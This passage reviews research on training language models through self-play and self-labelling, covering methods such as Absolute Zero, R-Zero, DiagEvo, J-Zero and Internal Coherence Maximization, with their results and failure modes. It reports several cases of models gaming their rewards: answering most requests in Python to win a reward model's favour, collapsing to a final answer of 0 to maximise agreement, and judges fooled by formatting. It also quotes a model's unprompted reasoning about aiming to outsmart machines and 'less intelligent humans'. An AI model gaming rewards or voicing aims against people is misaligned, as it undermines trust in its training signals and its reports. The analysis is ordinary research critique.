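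### Answers computed by Python

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids voting on answers by building every task around a program whose output Python can compute. The model, acting as proposer, writes a short program and an input. The system runs the program twice and rejects it if it fails, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise the output becomes the answer key, so the model cannot supply a wrong key the way it could if it wrote its own unit tests.

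Suppose a program doubles a number and adds one, so the input 5 gives the output 11. In *deduction*, the solver gets the program and the input and predicts the output. In *abduction*, it gets the program and the output and looks for an input, and any input that yields 11 counts. In *induction*, it gets some input–output pairs with a short description and writes a program that must work on pairs the solver was not given. The only example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

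The proposer's reward is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the solver's success rate, except that it is zero when the solver always or never succeeds. The reward is 0.875 for a task the solver gets right one time in eight, and 0.125 for one it gets right seven times in eight. Chen and colleagues' rule would treat a problem with two matching answers the same as one with three.

This training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average over coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparison model, one trained on tens of thousands of human-written problems. The mathematics average rose most, from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the training tasks were about code. Larger models gained more, with 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-written data.

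Zhao and colleagues take the jump in mathematics as a sign of general reasoning. As further evidence, they report that six models trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points on mathematics. However, four of the six started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. The two that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. A gain of 15.2 points is still far larger, so the choice of tasks may well matter, but the starting point explains part of the difference.

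Learning the answer format could also explain the gains. In this training a badly formatted answer loses 1 point and a well-formatted wrong one loses 0.5, so the model learns format directly, and a habit of reasoning first and then marking a final answer would help on mathematics as much as on code. The main results include no format-only run to test this. Self-play raised the plain Qwen2.5-7B from 39.8 to about 46.8, while the instruction-tuned version scores 46.7 without self-play. For this model, self-play therefore raised the base score about as much as ordinary post-training did. Instruction tuning teaches more than format, so this comparison can't replace a format-only run.

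The Llama version sometimes wrote alarming passages in its reasoning that nothing in the tasks had prompted, including one about its aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

### Answers chosen by vote

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the majority vote but changes how the two roles are trained. A challenger and a solver start from the same model and train in turns, one frozen while the other learns. The challenger's reward is highest when about half of the solver's attempts agree, and it shrinks when the challenger writes several similar questions. The challenger then writes a large batch of questions, and the solver trains on those where its answers agree neither too much nor too little, with the majority answers as labels.

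The R-Zero abstract reports that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on mathematics and 7.54 on general reasoning tests. Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.81 points on general reasoning after three rounds. According to the R-Zero project page, the gains outside mathematics prove that the method strengthens underlying capabilities. They are evidence against the model having learned only particular mathematical facts. However, better answer formatting would also raise scores across subjects, because the scorer has to find a final answer in every one. The abstract mentions no format-only control.

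Two later papers reran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base and found very different gains on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, mostly because their starting scores differed. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.4 percent before training and 90.1 after, a gain of about 18 points. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.0 before and 92.3 after, a gain of about 5. The untrained model is the same in both papers, so the gap of nearly fifteen points in its score probably comes from a difference in prompts or answer extraction. The problem does not affect every model equally, since the two papers' starting scores for Qwen3-8B-Base agree to within a point.

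### Answers scored by a reward model

Rewards based on votes or programs require answers that a computer can compare. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) extends training to open-ended requests by using a *reward model*, a separate network that predicts how much people would like a response. The solver writes several responses to each instruction, and the reward for each is its score relative to the average. The challenger's reward is the negative of that average, so it does best by writing instructions that the solver handles badly.

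The game sometimes ended in nonsense when played this way. With an earlier reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not they asked for code. Kuba and colleagues kept training stable by adding a second score, in which a frozen copy of the starting model rates each exchange on seven criteria. Two of these are how clearly the response is written and whether the user would like its form and style.

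The challenger's instructions became harder, but they were not always sensible. After 1,000 rounds, one called for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using the air in a 12-litre scuba tank. The solver's answer gave the water pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, but the correct figure is about eleven times. The loop has no step that checks such figures.

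GPT-4o judged responses from the trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against those of the original model. A model compared with itself should win about a third of the time, with ties and losses making up the rest. After self-play, the model won 40.6 percent of comparisons, nearly the same as the 40.9 percent it won after training on Alpaca, an existing collection of instructions. When self-play followed the Alpaca training, its win rate rose to 43.1 percent, but performance fell on some groups of requests, including those that resemble ordinary chatbot use.

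Kuba and colleagues ran no format control, and designing one would be hard, because layout is part of what people like in responses to open-ended requests. But a judge may prefer good layout to good content. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with some small experiments, tested nine judge models on 50 examples in which formatting could mislead them. Only one model chose the better response more than half the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 28 percent of cases. All nine improved when given a written list of criteria, with DeepSeek-V3.2 rising to 74 percent. Fifty examples are few, but the pattern also held for misleading length and tone.

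### Answers from documents, searches and tools

A challenger that writes questions from memory can get its facts wrong, and the solver has the same memory. *SPICE* (2025) addresses both problems by having the challenger draw its tasks from a large collection of web documents. It reports better results in mathematics and general reasoning than self-play without documents. Its conclusion does not mention a format-only comparison.

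Training on questions written from documents can also teach a model facts it didn't already know. For example, a model could learn about the invented cure Hoibalbali from a question based on a document that names it, but not from training on votes. A higher score after training on document-based questions is therefore weaker evidence of latent knowledge than the same score after training on votes.

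In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained models to look things up. The proposer starts from an answer, such as the name "Dr. Will Boyd", searches for information about it and writes a difficult question with that answer. The solver then receives everything the proposer found, mixed with four unrelated documents, and has to answer without searching. If it fails, the program discards the question. If it succeeds, the solver tries again several times with only the search engine, and another language model checks these answers against the original.

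The unrelated documents rule out questions that make sense only for the pages the proposer found. For example, a proposer that had found five biographies could ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?", which is easy to answer from those five pages but impossible from a search of everything. Without the checking step, the average on simpler questions fell from 60.0 to 49.5. The method still relies on human data, because the starting answers come from public training sets.

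With self-play, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 22.3 to 48.7 percent on seven question-answering tests, and its instruction-tuned version rose from 41.5 to 49.5. Most of the untuned model's 26-point gain is therefore improvement that instruction tuning had already given the other model, presumably including the ability to call a search tool and give a definite answer. The 8-point gain is the better estimate of what self-play adds to a model that already has these skills. The main text reports no run that trained the model on format alone.

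Freezing the proposer hurt performance here, unlike in the multiplication experiment. When only the solver learned, the instruction-tuned model reached 44.2 percent. The solver soon answered about 90 percent of the frozen proposer's questions, and its scores on some outside tests then began to fall. The difference may be that three-digit arithmetic leaves less room for harder questions than web search does. *Dr. Zero* (2026) also trains search agents on their own questions and reports that they match or exceed strong agents trained on human-supplied questions and answers.

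Tasks that involve acting, such as changing a booking through a company's software, need a check on the outcome. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), the model first tries out the available tools and then writes a task in four parts: an instruction, a program that checks the result, a solution that should pass and failed attempts that should not. Running the program on the solution and the failed attempts can reveal whether it rejects or accepts everything. Chen and colleagues' unit tests had no such safeguard. After training on the tasks that passed this filter, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more than doubled its performance on two tests of tool use. The abstract gives no format-only result, although a malformed tool call would fail a task just as a bad plan would.

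### Systems from 2026

Two systems from 2026 reportedly score higher than R-Zero. In one of them, DiagEvo (Wei and colleagues), a second language model studies the solver's mistakes. One of their examples is the equation log₂(*x* − 1) + log₂(*x* − 5) = 3. Algebra gives *x* = 3 ± 2√3, but both logarithms exist only if *x* is greater than 5, which rules out 3 − 2√3. The solver checked this condition in one attempt but not in another. The second model compared the two attempts and recorded "missing domain checks" as a cause of error. The challenger then wrote new questions that required such checks. Once the solver's answers were consistent across attempts on enough of these questions, the system stopped targeting that cause.

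DiagEvo also keeps a question only if the leading answer has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. This reduces the number of labels decided by chance, but it cannot catch an error that most attempts share.

Wei and colleagues compare several designs by their average score on nine tests. They ran R-Zero themselves and took the scores for Absolute Zero and SPICE from an earlier paper that used the same procedure.

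| System | Source of the answer | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 41.8 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Python | 46.9 | 52.8 | 35.5 |
| R-Zero | votes | 47.9 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| *SPICE* | documents | 50.2 | 53.9 | 38.4 |
| Wei and colleagues | votes, with diagnosis of errors | 53.5 | 57.4 | 41.9 |

On the two Qwen models, Python's perfect answer keys bring no advantage over votes, perhaps because Absolute Zero trains on code while most of these tests are in mathematics. The starting model matters more than the source of the answers, and every method improves OctoThinker, the weakest model, the most.

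Some of OctoThinker's gain seems to come from learning the answer format. GPQA-Diamond, one of the nine tests, has four options per question, so guessing scores about 25 percent, but OctoThinker scores 15.7 before training. A model most easily scores that far below chance when many of its responses contain no choice that the scorer can read. DiagEvo raises the score by about 19 points, to 35.0, and a model could gain about nine of those points just by learning to state a guess clearly. The main text doesn't report a run that trains only on format, which could measure this effect.

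DiagEvo is also not purely self-taught. A separate, instruction-tuned model diagnoses the errors, and Wei and colleagues use 600 labelled questions to choose which training checkpoint to report. These questions are separate from the test set, which makes this method sounder than picking the checkpoint with the best test score.

In J-Zero, Chu and colleagues replace the vote with a reward model that trains alongside the challenger and the solver. They get new preferences from pairs of responses whose order they can assume. The solver's answer should be better than the challenger's, because only the solver trains to answer well, and an answer assembled from solved sub-problems should be better than one written in a single pass.

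They tested these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8 as an outside judge. The solver's answer won 88 percent of its comparisons at first and about 66 percent later. The assembled answer won 21 percent in the first round, so most of the early labels were wrong. It did not pass 50 percent until the fourth round.

Over ten rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 9.47 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.23 on open-ended ones, while R-Zero peaked after two rounds. With a frozen reward model, the gains were 7.81 and 6.79, so training the reward model mattered mainly for open-ended tasks. The 9.47-point gain is an average of 6.9 points in mathematics, 9.9 in general reasoning and 11.6 on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, many of them about the form of a response. Because instruction-following improved more than mathematics, a control for format is even more desirable,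 but the main text has none. Chu and colleagues also used the benchmark scores to decide when to stop training.

*LongZero* (2026) recounts that researchers had also extended self-written tasks to games and agents by October 2026. All of these systems depend on what the proposer asks, because a capability it never asks about gets no direct practice. Yu and colleagues had several large models each write 1,000 requests without examples and measured the variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0, GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 scored lower. Each model favoured different subjects. When a proposer could draw on a full set of 175 human-written requests, the score rose to 29.1, above the human set's own score of 20.0. Naming a topic, as Chen and colleagues do, had an intermediate effect. A run without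 human examples can therefore miss abilities that the model has.

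## Why long runs on self-written problems stall or collapse

The problems a model writes also change as training continues, often for the worse. When Chu and colleagues ran R-Zero for ten rounds, its scores peaked after two. Training may have brought out all the ability the model had by then, in which case the peak score measures that ability. Or the loop may have stopped producing useful training data while some ability was still latent, which would make the peak score only a lower limit on what the model could do.

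### The gate and the reward

A self-play system has one rule for which tasks enter training and another for rewarding the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) varied the two rules separately. In its experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base writes short Python programs with inputs and then, as the solver, predicts what each program prints. A strict *gate*, like the one in Absolute Zero, admits a program only if it finishes and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, every readable task enters training.

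The solver's reward was either *grounded* or based on *agreement*. The grounded reward was 1 if the prediction matched Python's output and 0 otherwise. The agreement reward was the share of 16 attempts that gave the same answer, so if 12 attempts agreed, each of those 12 got 0.75, whether or not the answer was right. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate. Success meant matching the true output if the proposer was grounded, or the proposer's claimed output if it was ungrounded.

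Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight combinations, then repeated them in a small artificial language whose programs always return a single integer. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | grounded | grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Strict | agreement | grounded | 0.67 | 0.63 |
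| Strict | agreement | ungrounded | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | grounded | grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | grounded | ungrounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | agreement | grounded | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | agreement | ungrounded | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, every run with the gate learned, while accuracy fell to nearly zero in every run without it. The agreement reward fails because the attempts can earn the maximum reward by all giving the same answer, whatever the task. Once they do, all attempts score the same, so training can't correct the model. Within about 200 steps, the difference between agreement and accuracy was close to 1, its maximum.

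The grounded reward fails differently because, without the gate, the proposer writes programs whose output depends on random ordering or how Python displays decimals, for example. If a program prints a set in an order that changes between runs, a solver can predict a valid order and still be marked wrong. If enough tasks are like this, the reward carries little information.

The small language cannot produce such programs, and grounded solvers trained in it stayed near their starting accuracy even without the gate. The paper's claim that no reward suffices without a gate therefore holds for Python but not for a language that already guarantees clear answers, as Pu and colleagues acknowledge. The test in the small language had only 150 questions, so the difference between an accuracy of 0.58 without the gate and 0.60 with it is three questions. The test is good evidence of collapse under the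 agreement reward, but weak evidence that the gate improves learning. The stable agreement runs also don't show that a model can train on its own judgement alone, because Python still checked every task.

With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, Python accuracy collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer was grounded, meaning it had access to true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, so the solver's attempts settle on a common answer sooner, and the solver's reward doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct. This explanation is less certain than the finding about the gate. It fits poorly with their statement that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, and in the small language the run with the grounded proposer ended with the higher accuracy.

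A gate that lets through some tasks that fail its check can do damage before test accuracy drops much. Pu and colleagues let through a fixed share of the failing tasks, using the agreement reward and an ungrounded proposer. At 5 percent, the difference between agreement and accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20 percent, but 0.004 at 40 percent. At 40 percent, a broader average that included other kinds of tasks was still slightly above its starting value.

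The strict gate prevented collapse, but learning still stalled. In the fully grounded run, learning was fast for about 160 steps, slowed while the solver reused old tasks, and stopped after about step 440. In the run with the agreement reward and an ungrounded proposer, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's outputs were entering training by the late stage. Pu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of new tasks at the right difficulty. Loosening the gate lowered performance. A run that began admitting 5 percent of the invalid tasks after step 150 scored 0.481 at step 500, compared with 0.686 with the strict gate.

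### Agreement on valid problems

A model can learn to give matching answers rather than correct ones, even when every problem is valid. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems written by people, rewarding answers that matched the majority of 32 attempts. When the model trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems, its accuracy on separate contests roughly doubled, at first rising about as fast as it did when rewards were based on the true answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward for matching answers jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question.

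Always answering 0 is an ideal strategy under this reward, because the model's answers then always match its own majority. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on some questions can correct its answers to others, but it can also spread a habit like this one.

DAPO's problems have definite answers, so a gate that only rejects invalid tasks would not have prevented this collapse. Pu and colleagues' agreement runs may have stayed stable partly because their penalty for drifting from the starting model was ten times stronger. The difficulty of the problems also affects stability. Shafayat and colleagues selected the third of DAPO's problems on which the largest share of the starting model's answers agreed, which requires no answer key. Training on this easier third avoided the collapse for three passes through the data and did about as well as training on the full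 set with true answers.

They also had the untrained model vote on every problem once and kept the resulting labels fixed. This removed the instability and gave comparable performance, which suggests that most of the gain was already available in the starting model's votes.

After a collapse, a model's score can greatly understate what it can do. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. On a question about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a problem about a spinning wheel. All its attempts agreed on 0, so they earned full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also describes correct reasoning followed by a final 0.

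### Labels that get worse as problems get harder

R-Zero trains its solver only on questions where 3 to 7 of 10 attempts match the most common answer. This excludes trivial questions, but the most common answer is also less reliable on the questions that remain.

Huang and colleagues measured the harm in R-Zero by having stronger models answer samples of its questions. GPT-4o checked 200 questions from each of three rounds, and Gemini checked a separate sample that covered a fourth round.

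| Round | Labels correct, by GPT-4o | Labels correct, by Gemini | Mathematics score, Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The two graders' scores differ by 8 to 14 points, so the exact level is uncertain, but both show a steep decline. The questions that passed the filter also became harder. The solver from round 1 answered 59 percent of the round 1 questions correctly and 47 percent of the round 3 questions.

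The mathematics score rose for three rounds while label accuracy fell, and it was still above the untrained model's 42.6 after falling in round 4. A smaller, 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round, when 70.6 percent of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues conclude that label errors are not the main cause of the decline, since no single level of accuracy triggers it. The comparison rules out a common threshold, but it may take fewer errors to cause a decline in a small model than in a large one.

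Using separate sets of weights to write and solve the problems helped. When one set did both, only 32.6 percent of the labels were correct by round 3, and the mathematics score peaked after round 1. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

Other systems show that the decline depends on how the questions are chosen. *AERO* (2026), which also moves towards harder problems, reports that majority-vote accuracy fell to 35 percent by the last of five rounds. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the model labels an existing pool of questions, and its labels become more accurate over three rounds.

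### Proposers that repeat themselves

A proposer can also keep earning its reward while its questions become more and more alike, a problem researchers call *curriculum collapse*. Simple measures of variety may miss it. For example, 563 + 247 − 189 and 412 + 358 − 176 share no numbers but require the same skill. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) calls this the "diversity illusion", a term borrowed from the developers of the R-Diverse system. R-Zero penalises similar wording only within a single batch, so the challenger can still return to the same kind of problem later.

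Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, tracked R-Zero's questions over five rounds. Nearly all the narrowing happened between the first and second, while measures of repeated wording stayed flat. Over the same interval, the solver's average agreement on new questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 0.71 to 0.92 with the 8-billion one. (The paper labels this measure "difficulty", but it compares the values with an upper limit on solver accuracy, so higher seems to mean easier.)

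This can be consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that questions become harder, because they tested only questions that had passed the filter. By the last round, 6.4 percent of the 8-billion-parameter model's questions fell within the accepted range. Most new questions can therefore be too easy while the few that enter training are hard or badly posed.

*Vocabulary dropout* forces the proposer to vary its questions. In each batch, the program blocks a random 15 or 25 percent of the word fragments the proposer could write, except those the format requires. The blocked set keeps changing, so the proposer can't rely on one template for long. After five rounds of ordinary R-Zero, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 39.4 percent on six mathematics tests, barely up from 38.9 before training. With 25 percent blocked, it averaged 43.8. For the 4-billion-parameter model, blocking 15 percent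 raised the average from 38.3 to 39.3, but blocking 25 percent lowered it to 36.5.

Dineen and colleagues tested the questions separately from their labels by training a fresh 4-billion-parameter model only on problems whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed. Training on problems written with dropout gave an average score of 41.3, against 38.2 for ordinary problems, so the benefit doesn't depend on how the original loop graded answers. But dropout did not fix the labels. The share that were correct fell in every condition, from 56–81 percent in the first round to 32–39 percent in the last.

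Mishra's system, Prism, rewards variety of subject. It sorts problems into 128 groups by meaning and multiplies the proposer's usual reward by

1 + 5 · exp(−*n*/*n̄*),

where *n* is a running count of recent questions in the group and *n̄* is the average count over all groups. A question from an unvisited group earns six times the usual reward, and one from an averagely visited group about 2.8 times. A question that is too easy or too hard still earns nothing. Prism scored 3.98 points above R-Zero on AMC, a mathematics contest, and 3.68 above it on Minerva Math. The groups come from a human-written training set, so people still supplied a map of the subject.

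### Learnable information gain

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that self-play stalls when new rounds add data without adding patterns that the current model can learn. Repetitive questions and unanswerable ones both have this problem. The researchers split the shortest description of a dataset into reusable patterns and whatever remains unpredictable to a learner of limited size and computing time. Ten thousand copies of one sum contain almost nothing of either kind, while ten thousand random digits are unpredictable but have no pattern to learn.

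Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, turned a related idea into a measurement for each round. After round *t* − 1, they fine-tune a small separate model, Pythia-160M, on that round's questions and answers. They then compare its average loss per word fragment on the new data *D*ₜ with its loss on the old data *D*ₜ₋₁:

*C*ₜ = loss(*D*ₜ) − loss(*D*ₜ₋₁).

This difference is the *learnable information gain*. If the small model's loss is 1.2 on the old round and 1.5 on the new one, the gain is 0.3. If the small model fitted the old round perfectly, its loss there would equal the round's entropy *H*, and the definition would become

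*C*ₜ = KL(*D*ₜ ‖ *D*ₜ₋₁) + *H*(*D*ₜ) − *H*(*D*ₜ₋₁).

The first term measures how far the new round's distribution has moved from the old one, and the other two measure whether the data has become more or less varied. The formula measures less than its name suggests. A round of random text would score highly because it is hard to predict, even though it contains nothing to learn. The gain can also be zero when a round contains new material, if a drop in variety cancels out the shift in distribution. The formula also doesn't measure whether the data is correct.

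The gain can still warn that accuracy will stall or fall. Wang and colleagues predict that accuracy rises while the gain is positive, levels off as the gain approaches zero, and falls if training continues. When they ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds, the gain reached zero in round 3 and accuracy peaked in round 4. By round 15, accuracy on a single attempt had fallen from 43.0 to 28.9 percent, and pass@8 from 75.4 to 55.6 percent. The average number of different correct solutions among eight attempts had fallen from 2.6 to 1.4.

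This run reportedly scored answers against known correct answers instead of votes, so wrong labels should not explain the decline. The decline also complicates the view in the survey by Chen and colleagues that weak checking leads to a loss of diversity.

In six methods tested on the same base model, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that level raised average accuracy from 39.0 to 46.3. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score would have added only another 0.8 points. The pattern recurred with Llama-3.1-8B and on a coding task, though the number of runs is small.

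### Ability used up, or a broken loop?

The 15-round run gives reason to doubt that the model had used up its latent ability. At its peak, the model solved 43 percent of the problems on a single attempt but 75 percent at least once in eight attempts, so it could sometimes solve many problems that it had not learned to solve reliably.

Adding new questions can restart progress even if their answers are not provided. Once the gain had stayed low for two rounds, Wang and colleagues added questions from public mathematics collections but discarded the solutions, so the model still had to answer and grade them itself. The average mathematics score rose from 53.6 to 55.7. *RemoteZero* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about locations in satellite and aerial images. Test accuracy rose from 63.2 to 71.3 percent over six rounds and was levelling off, but it continued to improve when the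 researchers repeatedly doubled the pool of unlabelled questions. In both cases, a shortage of questions was at least partly responsible for the slowdown. The improvement from vocabulary dropout in the 8-billion-parameter model, which involved no outside questions, supports the same conclusion.

Documents are a less clear test because they can also teach a model new facts. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, the document-based *SPICE* beat R-Zero by 2.3 points with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but by only 0.1 with the 8-billion-parameter model. Better gating has so far prevented collapse but has not ended a plateau. Pu and colleagues recommend adding outside tasks when the proposer runs out of useful tasks, but they did not test this.

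Training on correct answers also helps, but the benefit can shrink after more rounds of self-play. Huang and colleagues trained R-Zero models further on labelled mathematics problems. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 48.4 to 51.3 after two rounds of self-play, but only from 49.1 to 49.6 after three. The 8-billion-parameter model still gained about three points after its third round. Running the loop too long may therefore make some of a model's remaining ability harder to elicit.

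When the questions are fixed, training is better described as running out of signal. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without using the answers. Accuracy soon levelled off but did not collapse. For nearly every problem, the model had settled on one answer, so voting no longer provided a signal to change its answers, even the wrong ones.

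## Experiments in which the model labels questions written by people

The 30 AIME problems came from a human contest, so in that run the model supplied only the answer key. When people write the questions, no proposer can drift towards repetitive or broken problems. The questions usually come with *golden labels*, the dataset's correct answers. Researchers can hide these from one model and train a second model on them, then compare the two to see how far the first model's own labels fall short.

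### How Internal Coherence Maximization chooses labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) turned each question into a claim for a base model to judge. In their mathematics task, the prompt contains a word problem and a proposed solution, and ends with "I think this Claim is". The label is True or False, whichever the model gives a higher probability as the next word. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together across the whole dataset.

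The score for a labelled dataset *D* has two parts. *Mutual predictability* measures how well the base model can predict each label from all the others:

P(*D*) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims),

where xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its label. The sum is high when the labels follow a single rule that the model recognises. The theory of Qiu and colleagues gives a reason to expect that rule to be the true one. But a model can also predict labels well by copying, for example when every label is True.

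*Logical consistency* works against such copying. People supply a rule about which labels contradict each other. In the mathematics task, two solutions with different final answers cannot both be True. In tasks that compare two responses, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be True. I(*D*) counts the contradictions, and the full score is

U(*D*) = α · P(*D*) − I(*D*),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50.

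A small example has two sums with two proposed answers each. The first two claims give 563 + 247 − 189 as 631 and 621, and the other two give 412 + 358 − 176 as 604 and 594. The rule is that exactly one answer to each sum is right. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Labels for 631, 621, 604, 594 | Probability of each label, given the other three | P(*D*) | I(*D*) | U(*D*) |
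|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.92 | −0.33 | 4 | −20.7 |

The labels in the first row are correct. Those in the second row are all wrong but break no rule, and they score badly only because the model gives "True" a low probability after a wrong sum. The third row contains two contradictory pairs, which the formula counts in both orders. It still gets the best score, because a penalty of 4 is small when α is 50. Wen and colleagues found in practice that maximising U(*D*) left many contradictions in the labels, so ICM also repairs them directly.

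Trying every combination of labels is infeasible for thousands of claims, so ICM builds the labelled set step by step. Its search is modelled on *simulated annealing*, which accepts many unhelpful changes early and few later. It begins by giving random labels to eight claims. Starting with random labels on every claim tended to trap the search in a poor solution, and starting with no labels left the task unclear to the model.

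At each step, the program picks a claim, preferably one that the rule links to claims it has already labelled. It gives the claim the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the current set. If this creates a contradiction, the program tries the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and keeps the one with the highest score, if it improves on the contradictory labels. A correct new label can therefore lead the program to correct an older wrong one. The program always keeps the resulting changes if the score is higher than before the step. If the score is lower, it keeps them with probability exp(Δ/*T*), where Δ is the (negative) change in score and the temperature *T* is 10/(1 + 0.99 ln *n*) at step *n*, with a minimum of 0.01.

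Suppose a new label has probability 0.9 and doesn't affect how well the model predicts the others, so adding it lowers the score by 5.3. The program would keep it 59 percent of the time at the first step, but less than 2 percent of the time at step 1,000. At that later step, it would still keep a label with probability 0.99 about two-thirds of the time. Late in the search, the program therefore rarely keeps a label unless it is nearly certain or makes the other labels easier to predict.

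### Results with golden, human and model-written labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on 2,000 to 2,600 claims for each of three main tasks. In GSM8K-verification, the model judges whether a solution to a grade-school word problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges whether an answer to a question that invites common misconceptions is correct. In Alpaca, it judges which of two responses to a request is more helpful and harmless. In a fourth task, the model is given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and picks the one the man wrote.

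| Task | No examples or training | Golden labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification | 48 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 65.5 (human labels) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Author gender | about 65 | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The figures are percentages of correct judgements. ICM scores within about one point of golden labels wherever these exist. It scores higher than labels from GPT-4o, a larger model with extensive training on human feedback. Contrast-consistent search, an earlier method that looks for consistent answers in a model's internal activations, scores 10 to 28 points lower than ICM on the first three tasks.

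On Alpaca, ICM's lead of 2.5 points was over a model trained on labels that each came from one person, not on golden labels. The test labels came from a majority of four people, so the lead suggests that ICM's labels were closer to that consensus than the noisy labels of single annotators were.

Wen and colleagues used the gender task to compare the model with people. They recruited five annotators, who labelled an estimated 60 percent of the test pairs correctly, compared with about 80 percent for ICM. A prompt containing 48 pairs labelled by the annotators failed to bring out the model's full ability, but only 53.8 percent of those labels were right, so the prompt gave the model little help. Later researchers measured the untrained model's accuracy at about 75 percent, ten points higher than Wen and colleagues had. If that figure is right, the model had most of its lead over the annotators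 before ICM was applied.

Wen and colleagues tested whether these tasks simply tolerate bad labels. They flipped some golden labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's, then used each set as examples in prompts. ICM's labels gave much better results. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's errors, unlike random ones, fit the model's own idea of the task. The method is also limited by its reliance on that idea, and it does no better than chance when the model has no salient idea of the task, as when the researchers arbitrarily preferred poems about the sun.

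### An assistant trained without human labels

In the revised version of their paper, Wen and colleagues used ICM to train a chat assistant from the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labelled which of two responses was better, and the researchers trained a reward model on these labels. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to earn high scores from the reward model. They trained a second assistant in the same way, but with production-grade human labels. The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained with ICM was better at chat and safety, and the other was better at mathematics and code.

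The first version of the paper used another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and reported a clearer win. The assistant trained without human labels won 60 percent of comparisons against the human-supervised assistant. Anthropic's released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training, won 92 percent against the same human-supervised assistant.

Conversations with an assistant are too long for all the labelled examples to fit in one prompt, so Wen and colleagues used fine-tuning instead of prompting. They split the data into groups, trained the model on all but one group, used the trained model to relabel the remaining group, and repeated the process. Where labels contradicted each other, they kept the one with the highest confidence and set the others to be consistent with it.

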